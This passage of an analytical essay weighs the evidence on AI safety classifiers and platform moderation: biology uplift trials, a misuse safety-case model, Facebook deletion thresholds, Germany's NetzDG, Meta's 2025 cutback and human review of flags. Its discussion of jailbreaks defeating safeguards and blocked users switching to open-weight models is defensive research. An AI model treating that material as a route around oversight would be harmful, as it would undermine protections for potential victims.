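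It is also unclear how many of the 22 people would have come to harm. About 76% of participants who discussed a personal problem said two to three weeks later that they had followed the chatbot's advice, and more than 60% did so even when the stakes were high. At the 76% rate, about 17 of the 22 would have followed some advice, though not necessarily the harmful part.

The trial can't measure the filter's effect on well-being because every group had the filter. Removing it for half the participants wouldn't have helped much. Between 6% and 8% of participants in each group became noticeably more depressed or anxious by the follow-up. Of the 1,151 people without the filter, about 11 would have seen a harmful reply, while about 80 would have got worse for other reasons. Even if the bad advice had harmed five of the 11, five extra cases would have been too few to distinguish from ordinary variation.

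The filter caught problems that a simpler safeguard, instructing GPT-4o to follow best practice and put safety first, apparently left in place. The instruction did not measurably reduce harmful advice, but there were so few harmful replies that Luettgau and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### How much does AI help add?

Researchers can estimate how much AI raises the chance of success by randomly giving it to some people and not others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in 2025, they worked on tasks that together modeled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The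 models' safety classifiers were off, so the difference between the groups estimates how much help a perfect block would remove.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

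Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If we apply those numbers to the invented crime, with 900 attempts caught and a 2% chance of success without AI, the amount of harm that blocking prevents remains very uncertain.

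| Effect of AI on the chance of success | Chance of success with AI | Crimes avoided by blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 times | 1.5% | −1.9 |
| 1.42 times | 2.8% | 3.0 |
| 2.62 times | 5.2% | 11.7 |

In the first row, AI gives people bad instructions, so blocking its output helps them succeed. This could sometimes happen, because the models in the trial often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

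The trial is weak evidence that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but there were only nine successes in total, so the trial had little chance of detecting even a doubling. They warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The participants were novices, and a trained biologist might ask better questions and catch more of the mistakes. The study also supplied the laboratory and materials, so it didn't test whether AI helps people obtain them. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help much more.

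Developers were already taking into account the possibility of serious uplift, meaning an increase in what people can do with AI help. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that several evaluations put its models "on the cusp" of its high-risk threshold. It also notes that Anthropic had activated stricter safeguards for its latest release. Those safeguards took effect in May 2025, a month before the trial began. The trial doesn't show that these precautions were mistaken, because the companies were guarding against a large effect and the trial was too small to rule one out.

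### Where else can a blocked user go?

In the laboratory trial, the internet group used search engines, textbooks and videos, and completed the core tasks about as often as the AI users did. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A novice whom a classifier blocked in mid-2025 may therefore have lost little, at least for skills that people learn partly by watching.

Open-weight models are a closer substitute. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without a safety classifier and without an account that a company could ban. A banned user might also open a new account with the original service.

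The value of a block against a determined user depends on how far open models lag behind the company's own model. If open models reach a dangerous ability 12 months later, the company's classifier can keep that ability from the user for at most 12 months, and the block prevents very little after that.

The gap in general benchmark scores is only a rough guide to this lag. An open model can be far behind the best one and still provide everything an offender needs to know. But small differences in reliability can matter a lot in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task in 36% of tries, compared with 12% for a model that gets each step right 90% of the time.

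Even a temporary block can be useful if other people use the time to prepare. Clymer and colleagues give the example of using AI to find and fix software vulnerabilities. If defenders fix the most serious ones before open models can exploit them, each later attack may do less damage.

How much harm one company's safeguards prevent depends partly on what other companies do, which is a reason for common rules. If five companies have equally good models and only one adds a classifier, it prevents very little harm because users can get the same help from the other four. But if all five add one and no open model is as good, their blocks could prevent a lot.

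### From the factors to a risk estimate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. The example that Clymer and colleagues wrote for misuse safeguards uses factors much like those in the product. It concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The main quantity is

uplift = risk with the protected assistant − risk without the assistant

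and each risk is

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage per success, *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who spends time *t* on an attempt succeeds, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend. The integral is simply the average chance of success across everyone who tries. (In the paper, the formula for the risk without an assistant contains the success curve for an unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake.)

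Safeguards enter the model as lost time. A developer hires people to get past them, records how long each request takes, and adds time for account bans. If getting a certain amount of help takes *E* extra weeks, then

*p*(*t* + *E*) with safeguards = *p*(*t*) without safeguards

Some people run out of patience before they make up the lost time, and those are the attempts that the safeguards prevent from succeeding.

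Suppose that 100 people try each year. Half give up after 10 weeks and half after 20, and getting past the safeguards doubles the time everything takes. A person who spends 20 weeks using the assistant with safeguards then has the same chance of success as someone who spends 10 weeks using the one without them.

| | No assistant | Unprotected assistant | Protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in 10 weeks | 1% | 3% | 1% |
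| Chance of success in 20 weeks | 2% | 6% | 3% |
| Expected successes a year | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

The developer multiplies the uplift of 0.5 successes a year by the damage per success and compares the result with its limit. The safeguards prevent 2.5 successes a year, which is the difference between the unprotected and protected assistants. Uplift alone is not a measure of how well the safeguards work, because a model too weak to help anyone could have an uplift near zero even if its safeguards were useless.

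As open models improve, people become more likely to succeed without the company's assistant, so the assistant's measured uplift shrinks even as the total risk grows. The estimate also assumes that blocked users keep making the same requests and spend longer getting past the safeguards, but some would switch to another model.

Clymer and colleagues propose that developers keep testing after release, because outsiders may discover and share new jailbreaks. In one simulation, a jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards, and the risk took three months to pass the limit. A developer that could repair its safeguards or restrict access within one month would have done so in time. For harms that need only a few requests, the developer might have no time to respond.

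They call this a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Experts have to guess the number of attempts and the damage from each success, and their errors multiply. If they set three inputs three times too high, the estimated risk is 27 times too high. The model is most useful for making a developer state its assumptions, so that others can see which ones the conclusion depends on.

### What do false blocks cost?

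At the 0.05% rate, a service with 10 million queries a day would refuse 5,000 of them, or about 1.8 million a year. If nearly all of these were harmless and each refusal delayed the user by ten minutes, the delays would total about 300,000 hours a year.

Some users would face many more of these refusals than others. If 1% of queries concerned biology or chemistry and all the refusals were among those queries, the system would refuse one in 20 of them. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did. A virologist could therefore face frequent refusals even if the average refusal rate were low.

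Defenders of blocking usually argue that a single successful attack could be catastrophic. Suppose an attack would kill 100,000 people and the blocks reduce its yearly probability by 1 in 10,000. The blocks would save an average of ten lives a year, and users would lose about 30,000 hours for each life saved. Most people would probably accept that. If the blocks reduced the probability by only 1 in 10 million, users would lose about 30 million hours for each life saved, and the case for blocking would be much weaker.

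Nobody can measure such small probabilities from past attacks, so the defence relies on estimates of the factors in the product. Without those estimates, a company could justify almost any block by imagining a large enough disaster. False blocks could also lead to deaths, for example by delaying vaccine research. The defence is therefore strongest for a narrow set of requests where experts can describe a plausible route from the answer to a mass-casualty attack and few legitimate users need the answer.

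For everyday harms, a company can often respond to a flag in a way that does little damage if the flag is wrong. In the British advice study, when the classifier flagged a harmless reply by mistake, the participant got a different one. A company can tolerate many false flags if this is the only consequence, but the approach won't help a researcher who needs the specific information that the system withholds.

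## What has automated enforcement on social media changed?

A block can also lead someone to drop the subject, reword the request or try another service. Most evidence about these reactions comes from social media, where companies have deleted posts automatically for years and researchers can measure what the same people post afterwards.

### Comments on either side of a threshold

People whose comments Facebook deleted would probably break more rules in the following weeks than people whose comments it left up, because people who write threats tend to write more of them. Comparing the two groups would therefore make deletion look harmful even if it helped. A randomized experiment would avoid this problem, but Facebook would have to leave some threats up on purpose.

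Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used Facebook's own thresholds instead. A classifier scores each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break the policy on violence and incitement. Facebook hides comments that score above one threshold, and readers see them only if they change a setting to show all comments. It deletes comments that score above a second, higher threshold and sends their authors a warning.

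Comments that score just above the deletion threshold are almost the same as those that score just below it, and the people who wrote them are also alike. If the two groups' later behaviour differs sharply, deletion is the likely reason. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

On Facebook the method has to be "fuzzy", because the score doesn't fully decide what happens. Users report some comments that score below the threshold, and other systems exempt some that score above it. The researchers therefore calculated

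effect of deletion = jump in the outcome at the threshold / jump in the share of comments deleted at the threshold

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Facebook deletes 20% of comments just below the threshold and 70% just above it, and that authors just above it later have 0.0585 fewer comments hidden or deleted, on average, than authors just below it. Crossing the threshold caused the deletion of only half of the comments, so the effect on those comments' authors is 0.0585 / 0.5, or 0.117 fewer. The estimate applies only to comments like these, which Facebook deleted because their score crossed the threshold.

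Because very few comments fall exactly on a threshold, Horta Ribeiro and his coauthors started with comments within 0.05 of it and gave the closest ones the most weight. One of the coauthors worked at Facebook's owner, Meta. The data covered 412 million comments by 1.3 million American adults from June to August 2022. The main outcome was the number of "interventions", meaning later comments that Facebook hid or deleted.

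| Group and outcome | Effect of deletion | Average just below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| First-time offenders over 7 days: interventions | −0.117 | 0.23 |
| First-time offenders over 7 days: comments and posts | −4.55 | 13 |
| Threads with up to 20 comments: interventions | −0.946 | 1.5 |
| Threads with up to 20 comments: comments | −13.16 | 27.7 |

Deletion cut later interventions by about half among first-time offenders and by more than 60% in short threads. Most of the reduction in short threads came from people other than the original author, since interventions still fell by 0.876 when the researchers excluded that author's comments. In longer threads they found no significant effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one.

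Repeat offenders, whom Facebook also suspended for a day, had 0.107 fewer interventions in the following week, not counting the suspension.

Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on anyone. For first-time offenders, the 95% interval ran from 0.011 fewer interventions to 0.026 more, so hiding is very unlikely to have an effect as large as deletion's at that threshold.

### What the fall in violations means

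The comparison looks sound. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran the same analysis on users' behavior before the comment in question and found no significant differences between the two sides of the threshold. They also found no sign that users were adjusting their comments to land just below it. It is harder to say what a fall in interventions means.

Facebook's moderation system both deleted the comments and counted the later violations. A user who learned to phrase threats so that the classifier missed them would appear to have stopped making them. The study has no independent measure of threats or violence. Arrests had the same weakness as a measure of the effect of Chicago's police list.

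People also wrote fewer comments of every kind after a deletion, which left them fewer chances to break a rule. In the first week, first-time offenders wrote about 35% less. If their comments had broken the rules at the same rate as before, this drop alone would have reduced interventions by about 0.08, more than two-thirds of the measured effect.

The researchers' answer to this is to follow people for longer.

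| Days after the comment | Effect on comments (95% interval) | Effect on interventions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −4.55 (−6.00 to −3.11) | −0.117 (−0.151 to −0.084) |
| 14 | −5.72 (−9.25 to −2.19) | −0.144 (−0.197 to −0.090) |
| 21 | −3.95 (−9.38 to 1.48) | −0.196 (−0.270 to −0.123) |
| 28 | −1.99 (−10.12 to 6.14) | −0.192 (−0.291 to −0.092) |

After 28 days, Facebook had still intervened less often against people whose comments it had deleted than against people whose comments it had left up, though the two groups had written about the same amount. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking rules but not from commenting.

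I would accept a weaker version of this.

The figures are running totals, so each later row still includes the first week. If deletion had prevented as many violations every week as it did in the first, the total would have reached about 0.47 by day 28. Instead, the total stopped growing after the third week. This suggests that people did not make up for the violations they had skipped, but it does not suggest that deletion was still deterring them a month later. The rows also cover different people, since the sample shrinks from 162,149 users at 7 days to 60,175 at 28. The last interval for comments is wide enough to include a drop of ten.

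Facebook already hides comments that score just below the deletion threshold, so the study compares deletion with hiding. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the full effect of deletion could therefore be larger than their estimate. The estimated effect on other people in a thread is larger for deletion than for hiding a visible comment, which is puzzling because most of them would never have seen a comment that was already hidden. Comments at the higher threshold may be more provocative to the few who do see them, or deletion may help by making it impossible to reply.

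The estimates also hold only at the thresholds Facebook was using. They are useful for deciding whether to move a threshold slightly, but they don't measure the effect of deleting an explicit threat that scores far above the threshold.

The author of a deleted comment also gets a warning, which may account for much of the effect of enforcement. In the first half of 2025, Meta let users clear a first minor violation by completing a short course on its rules. Nearly half of those who answered a question about it said they hadn't known the rule they broke, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). If ignorance is that common, explaining the rules could prevent some violations without deleting anything.

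### A German law and attacks on refugees

Facebook's data can't show whether fewer violent comments lead to less violence. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) examined whether moderation affects hate crimes, which authorities and charities record independently of the platforms.

They studied Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which parliament passed in 2017 after a wave of online hatred against refugees. From January 2018, social media companies with more than two million users in Germany faced fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove hateful content within 24 hours of a user's report.

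The researchers used a list of 10,080 attacks and other incidents against refugees from 2016 to 2019, compiled by two organizations that support refugees and victims of racism. About three-quarters of the information came from police data. Most incidents were damage to refugees' homes, and 1,693 were assaults.

If the law prevented attacks by reducing online hatred, attacks should have fallen most where people had been seeing the most of it. The researchers measured exposure in each municipality by the number of local people who followed the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. Attacks fell by 1% more for each standard deviation of additional followers per person.

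That is a small effect. The average municipality had just over two incidents in four years, so a 1% change shows up only when data from thousands of municipalities are combined.

They also compared Germany with a "synthetic" Germany, a weighted average of countries from a pool of 21. Before the law, hate crimes in this average had followed a similar path to Germany's. By this estimate, the law prevented about 250 violent hate crimes a year. The researchers left online hate speech out of the German figures because the law could have led people to report more of it. Using the same method, they found no effect on homicides, which the law should not have changed.

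The reduction was about twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person. Surveys found no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees. The researchers conclude that the law worked partly by making it harder for attackers to organize, and not by changing attitudes.

This is better evidence of reduced harm than any count of deleted posts, but it has several weaknesses. Attacks were already falling as the refugee crisis eased, and they might have fallen faster in AfD strongholds even without the law. This explanation is less likely because the researchers found similar trends in both kinds of municipality before the law, and the result held when they accounted for AfD votes and refugee numbers.

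The two estimates are also hard to reconcile. A reduction of 250 crimes is about a tenth of the anti-refugee incidents recorded in an average year, which seems like a lot if AfD strongholds improved only slightly more than other places. Both could be right if the law reduced attacks everywhere or prevented other kinds of hate crime. But the comparison between countries may also reflect the end of the refugee crisis, which affected Germany more than most of the other countries.

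NetzDG's effects are also evidence about stricter moderation in general rather than classifiers, because platforms' duty to remove a post began when a user reported it. On Twitter, refugee-related posts by the most toxic quarter of users became 19% less toxic after the law, and those by AfD followers about 5% less. A Google classifier scored the posts' toxicity, so the measure did not depend on Twitter's moderation. But the researchers could collect only posts that Twitter had not removed, so the figures combine the effect of deletion with any change in what people wrote.

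Nobody knows how many lawful posts the companies removed. The German government said in its 2020 evaluation that it lacked the data to judge the quality of the companies' decisions, according to the University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter*. Jiménez Durán and his coauthors found no increase in talk of censorship, but say a full assessment would have to include possible damage to free speech. Two of them, Müller and Schwarz, later suggested using language models to soften hateful posts instead of deleting them, arguing in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (2025) that this would distort discussion less.

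### Where banned communities go

Unlike deleting a comment, banning a forum can push a whole community off the platform. In 2015 the discussion site Reddit closed two large forums, one devoted to mocking fat people and the other to racism. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) found that many of the forums' users left Reddit, and that those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. The other forums they joined did not become more hateful. The ban worked for Reddit, but the study did not follow the people who left.

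In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed two banned communities to new websites. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers after moving. But members of one, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, showed more signs of toxicity and radicalization than before. The number of members who follow a community to its new site is not enough to judge a ban, because a smaller community can do more harm than a larger one if the people who remain are the most dangerous.

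Closing an independently run site is harder. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) examines the 2022 campaign against Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organized harassment. Several technology companies stopped serving the forum, and part of its activity moved to the messaging service Telegram, but the forum came back within weeks.

Germany's experience suggests that stricter moderation need not drive ordinary users away. Jiménez Durán and colleagues estimate that the number of people using the affected platforms rose by 8.1% compared with other large websites and other countries. But their traffic data cover only seven major sites, so they would not show a few thousand extremists moving to a small one.

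The hate crime figures don't have this gap, because attacks organized on another service would still be in the data. If the researchers' comparison is right, any reduction they measured already accounts for attackers moving to other services.

### What happened when Meta cut back

In January 2025, Meta reduced automatic enforcement against less serious violations and planned to rely more on users' reports to find them. It kept searching for illegal and severe content, such as terrorism and child exploitation. It also ended its American fact-checking program and loosened its rules on hateful speech.

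Meta was removing millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals were mistakes. To reduce these mistakes, Meta switched off automated systems that made too many errors, raised the thresholds of others, and sometimes required several reviews before a removal, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025).

Meta removed 366 million pieces of spam in the first quarter of 2025, down from 730 million, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half in the first quarter and by more than 75% by the second.

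Mistakes can fall without the systems becoming more accurate, because a company may simply be removing less. If 15 of a company's 100 removals are wrong, it can halve its mistakes by making 50 removals with the same error rate. Social Media Today's *Meta Outlines Latest Data on Content Removals and Fake Accounts* makes this objection.

Precision is a better test, and Meta began publishing it later that year. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026. If Meta measured these figures the same way as its estimate for December 2024, precision improved, but much less than the number of mistakes fell.

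Meta also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. People posted hundreds of billions of items, so there could still have been hundreds of millions of mistakes.

Any harm from fewer removals should show up as a higher prevalence of violating content, which Meta estimates from labeled samples of content. Meta reported little change in prevalence for most kinds of violation. The clearest exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook.

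| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Higher than in Q1 | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers, which changed how they labeled samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
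| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Measured prevalence roughly tripled in a year and a half. Meta blamed its own cutback for the increase in the second quarter of 2025, and it had no obvious reason to say so if it wasn't true. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes how prevalence fell after the company adjusted its detection systems late that year. In the first half of 2026, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% after Meta used language models to find more of it. Automatic enforcement therefore probably reduces how much prohibited content people see.

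But nobody can say how much of the tripling came from the cutback. Meta has not published results for a comparison group that kept the old rules. Better labeling had raised measured prevalence once before, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), and Meta gave it as the main explanation for the rise in late 2025. Wars and other violent events can also put more graphic footage online under any policy. In March 2026, Meta said it would start using AI to help measure prevalence, which could change the numbers again.

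A stable figure can be just as misleading. The digital rights group SMEX argues that the new rules changed how Meta assesses violations such as hate speech, so the stable figures probably don't reflect what is on its platforms.

According to *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analyzed almost 8 million Facebook comments directed at members of Congress and found that abuse had tripled since Meta changed its rules. The analysis doesn't rely on Meta's own count. However, Donald Trump returned to office in the same month as the rule change, and political anger might have risen anyway. Comments to the same politicians on a platform that had kept its rules would have made a useful comparison.

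The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, tested how Instagram responds to user reports, which Meta now relies on more heavily. Its researchers reported 253 accounts and posts that they considered hateful or extremist, and Instagram removed 19, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026). In 20 cases, Instagram said it didn't have the capacity to review the report. These results are a reason to doubt that user reports can replace automatic detection, but without the same test from before 2025, they don't show that Instagram got worse.

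### What carries over to private conversations with an AI

A threat on Facebook can frighten the people who read it, so deleting it quickly does some good even if the author's behavior never changes. A private conversation with a chatbot usually has no other reader. Blocking a reply can still withhold dangerous help, but it doesn't protect an audience unless the user would have published the result, for example by posting a fake nude image of a classmate.

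Two of the other benefits also depend on other people being present. The improvement in Facebook's short threads came mostly from people other than the author. In Germany, the law had its largest effect on attacks by groups, which may have been using social media to organize. A chatbot doesn't normally connect angry users with each other.

The effect on first-time offenders is more likely to carry over to chatbots, because a warning could teach their users a rule too. But a chatbot user who drops a request doesn't get the answer, while a Facebook user who tones down his comments can still take part in the discussion. The chatbot user therefore has more reason to reword his request or try another model. If he succeeds, the company sees fewer flags and may conclude that the warning worked.

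For users in distress, fewer flags could even be a bad sign. Facebook wants people to stop posting threats because the posts themselves do harm. When a teenager tells a chatbot that she wants to die, the message only reveals the danger she is already in. If a warning leads her to stop saying so, the company will record fewer flags, but she will be no safer and will be harder to help.

AI companies could apply the method more easily than the results. They already have scores and thresholds, so they could compare users just above and just below the score that triggers a warning. It would be harder to find an outcome that matters and happens often enough to measure. If a company had as many users near its threshold as the seven-day Facebook analysis did, and 1 in 10,000 of them later seriously injured someone, that would be about 16 people in total, too few to detect the effect of a warning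 even if it halved the risk.

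## What does human review add to an automated flag?

A company can send warnings automatically, but before closing an account or calling the police, it usually has someone read the flagged conversation. The reviewer can dismiss wrong flags and choose a better response to correct ones. For example, if two conversations have the same score for self-harm, one might call for a hotline number and the other for an urgent message to a parent.

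Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose the invented service's reviewers recognize 90% of the dangerous conversations they read and correctly dismiss 95% of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Precision | Share of all dangerous conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 900 | 9,999 | 8% | 90% |
| Confirmed by one reviewer | 810 | 500 | 62% | 81% |
| Confirmed by a second reviewer as well | 729 | 25 | 97% | 73% |

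One reviewer removes about 9,500 false flags. But the numbers in the last column can only fall, because a reviewer who sees only flagged conversations can dismiss a dangerous one but can't add one that wasn't flagged. The bottom row also assumes that the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. They read the same conversation, so an ambiguous sentence may well mislead both, or they may disagree about it, as OpenAI's staff have over referrals.

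Reviewers would have to read all 9,989,101 unflagged conversations to find the 100 dangerous ones that the classifier missed, which would take about 830,000 hours at five minutes each. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an evaluation of a mental health chatbot, describes two checks that require less reading. In the first, a language model searched for signs of suicide risk or self-harm that the safety classifier had missed, and psychologists reviewed what it found. In the second, clinicians read a random sample of 600 of the 20,000 conversations without seeing either system's results. The evaluators reported the failure rate as an upper limit of 3/600, or 0.5%. At that limit, there would be 100 conversations in which someone at risk was never offered crisis resources.

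Checking unflagged cases makes a system less dependent on its classifier. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in an American food assistance program. If the AI detected fewer errors than expected, 17 jurisdictions met the target when staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 met it when staff also gave unflagged cases an ordinary review. But in the combined system, nobody looked again at a flagged case that a reviewer had failed to correct.

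### What happens when the queue grows

At five minutes each, the service's 10,899 original flags take about 900 hours to review. The lower threshold produces 30,947 flags, which take about 2,600 hours. Reviewers see 50 more dangerous conversations at the lower threshold, and each takes about 33 hours of additional review to find, compared with about one hour each at the original threshold.

If these flags arrive over a month and the company has 1,000 reviewer hours a month, its staff can keep up at the original threshold. At the lower threshold, they end the first month with almost 1,600 hours of unread flags. If they review flags in order, a conversation flagged on the last day of that month waits about seven weeks, which is too late to stop someone who plans to hurt a person the next weekend. The staff could avoid the delay by spending less than two minutes on each flag, but they would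 probably make more mistakes. A company can also have a second classifier check flags first, as Anthropic's two-stage system does, but that classifier will drop some dangerous conversations too.

Hospital staff have long had to deal with too many alerts. Many American hospitals use a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that 14.5% of the patients the model flagged had or developed sepsis. But the model scores each patient repeatedly, and when the researchers counted individual predictions, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts after nurses reported getting too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The article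 points out that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff don't have time to act on them.

*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on patient monitors, covers 48 studies of alerts. Their effects were mainly negative in 30 studies and positive in 14. Some staff ignored alarms, including ones that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and some switched them off.

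The most detailed figures come from a study of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care and accepted about 19% of them. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

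Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of new reminders didn't decline over the following months. Acceptance seems to have depended more on how many alerts appeared at one time, and how many of them were repeats, than on total workload. A chatbot company could therefore combine all of a user's flags into one case for reviewers to assess together.

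These results are only a rough guide to human review at AI companies. The study compared clinicians who differed in other ways, and ignoring a useless reminder is often the right decision. Alerts also interrupt doctors and nurses while they are treating patients, whereas reading flags is a safety reviewer's main job.

### Which decisions should people check?

If reviewers can't read everything, a company has to choose what they read. One method is to send them the conversations the AI classified with the least confidence, including some it didn't flag. Reviewers can then catch some of the cases the AI missed, but only those it classified with low confidence.

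Sending an AI's least confident decisions to human reviewers works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu tested six general-purpose language models on about 1,400 items from seven public safety tests, roughly half of them harmful. Each model decided whether to flag each item. Hu then set aside the half of the decisions the model was least confident about, as if for human review, and measured the errors among the rest.

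| Model | Error rate on all items | Error rate on the more confident half |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% |

Mistral's error rate fell by more than half and OLMo's by less than a quarter. OLMo missed 54% of the harmful items, often with high confidence, so many of its misses would never have reached a reviewer.

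A model's confidence can be accurate on average without helping reviewers choose which decisions to check. A model that assigns 80% confidence to every decision and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches its accuracy, but every decision gets the same score. OLMo was the best calibrated of the five models that Hu ranked, yet it benefited least from review. All six models were overconfident. Hu could largely correct this with a simple adjustment, but the decisions stayed in the same order of confidence, so reviewers would have received the same cases.

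No company could review half of its traffic, which would be 5 million conversations in the running example. Hu also measured only the errors left in the automated half and did not test whether people would correct errors in the other half.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a separate model to predict when a language model's moderation decision is wrong. This model uses the probabilities the language model assigns to its possible answers, the confidence it reports, and whether it labels the evidence or the policy as unclear. A company can also use the last signal to send cases with unclear evidence to a senior reviewer and to find policies that may need rewriting.

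One study compared the cost of each method, counting both reviewers' time and undetected mistakes. For GPT-4o mini on one set of texts, accepting every decision without review cost $127. Choosing cases for review by the best simple measure of confidence cost $132, slightly more than no review. The study's new method of choosing cases cut the cost to $38, and reviewers read 148 cases instead of 331. Results on videos were less consistent, and for two of the nine language models tested, the new method cost more than no review.

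Most of these researchers work for a company, Zefr, and their calculation assumes that reviewers catch every mistake they see. It also values a mistake by the business it loses when customers leave. In their setup, a review costs about 64% as much as a mistake. Reviewing a decision therefore saves money only if

chance that the AI is wrong > cost of a review / cost of a mistake

or 64% here. If a mistake cost 1,000 times as much as a review, the cutoff would be 0.1%. A company that counts only lost customers will review far fewer decisions than one that counts injuries.

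### Do reviewers overrule a wrong score?

A reviewer who sees a high score may go along with it even if the conversation looks harmless. Psychologists call this automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of mistake that result from it. These are omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which a person acts on a mistaken alarm despite evidence against it. People can also do the opposite and ignore a useful system after seeing it make mistakes.

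A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study human review of automated flags in real decisions. Since August 2016, workers on the county's child abuse hotline have seen a score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate a call. The score estimates the risk that the county will later remove a child from the home or receive another call about the child. If the score for risk of removal reaches 18, the system labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker who doesn't want to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

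For a time, the system calculated some of the model's inputs incorrectly, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 calls.

Workers investigated 66% of the cases labeled mandatory, but only 57% of those mislabeled as mandatory. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Among the investigated cases in that range, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

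The workers did not follow the score blindly, but they still investigated more than half of the families with a mistaken mandatory label, compared with about 45% of all families. Some of this difference is probably justified, since most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones and many of these families would have scored high anyway. The study measures whether workers agreed with a corrected score and whether the county then offered services, but not whether children were safer.

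De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records themselves. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. Reviewers at an AI company have less information. OpenAI staff can look at the user's earlier behavior, but they can't ask a neighbor or look up whether the user owns a gun. If reviewers have only the information the classifier had, they will find it harder to tell when the classifier is wrong.

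### REACH VET

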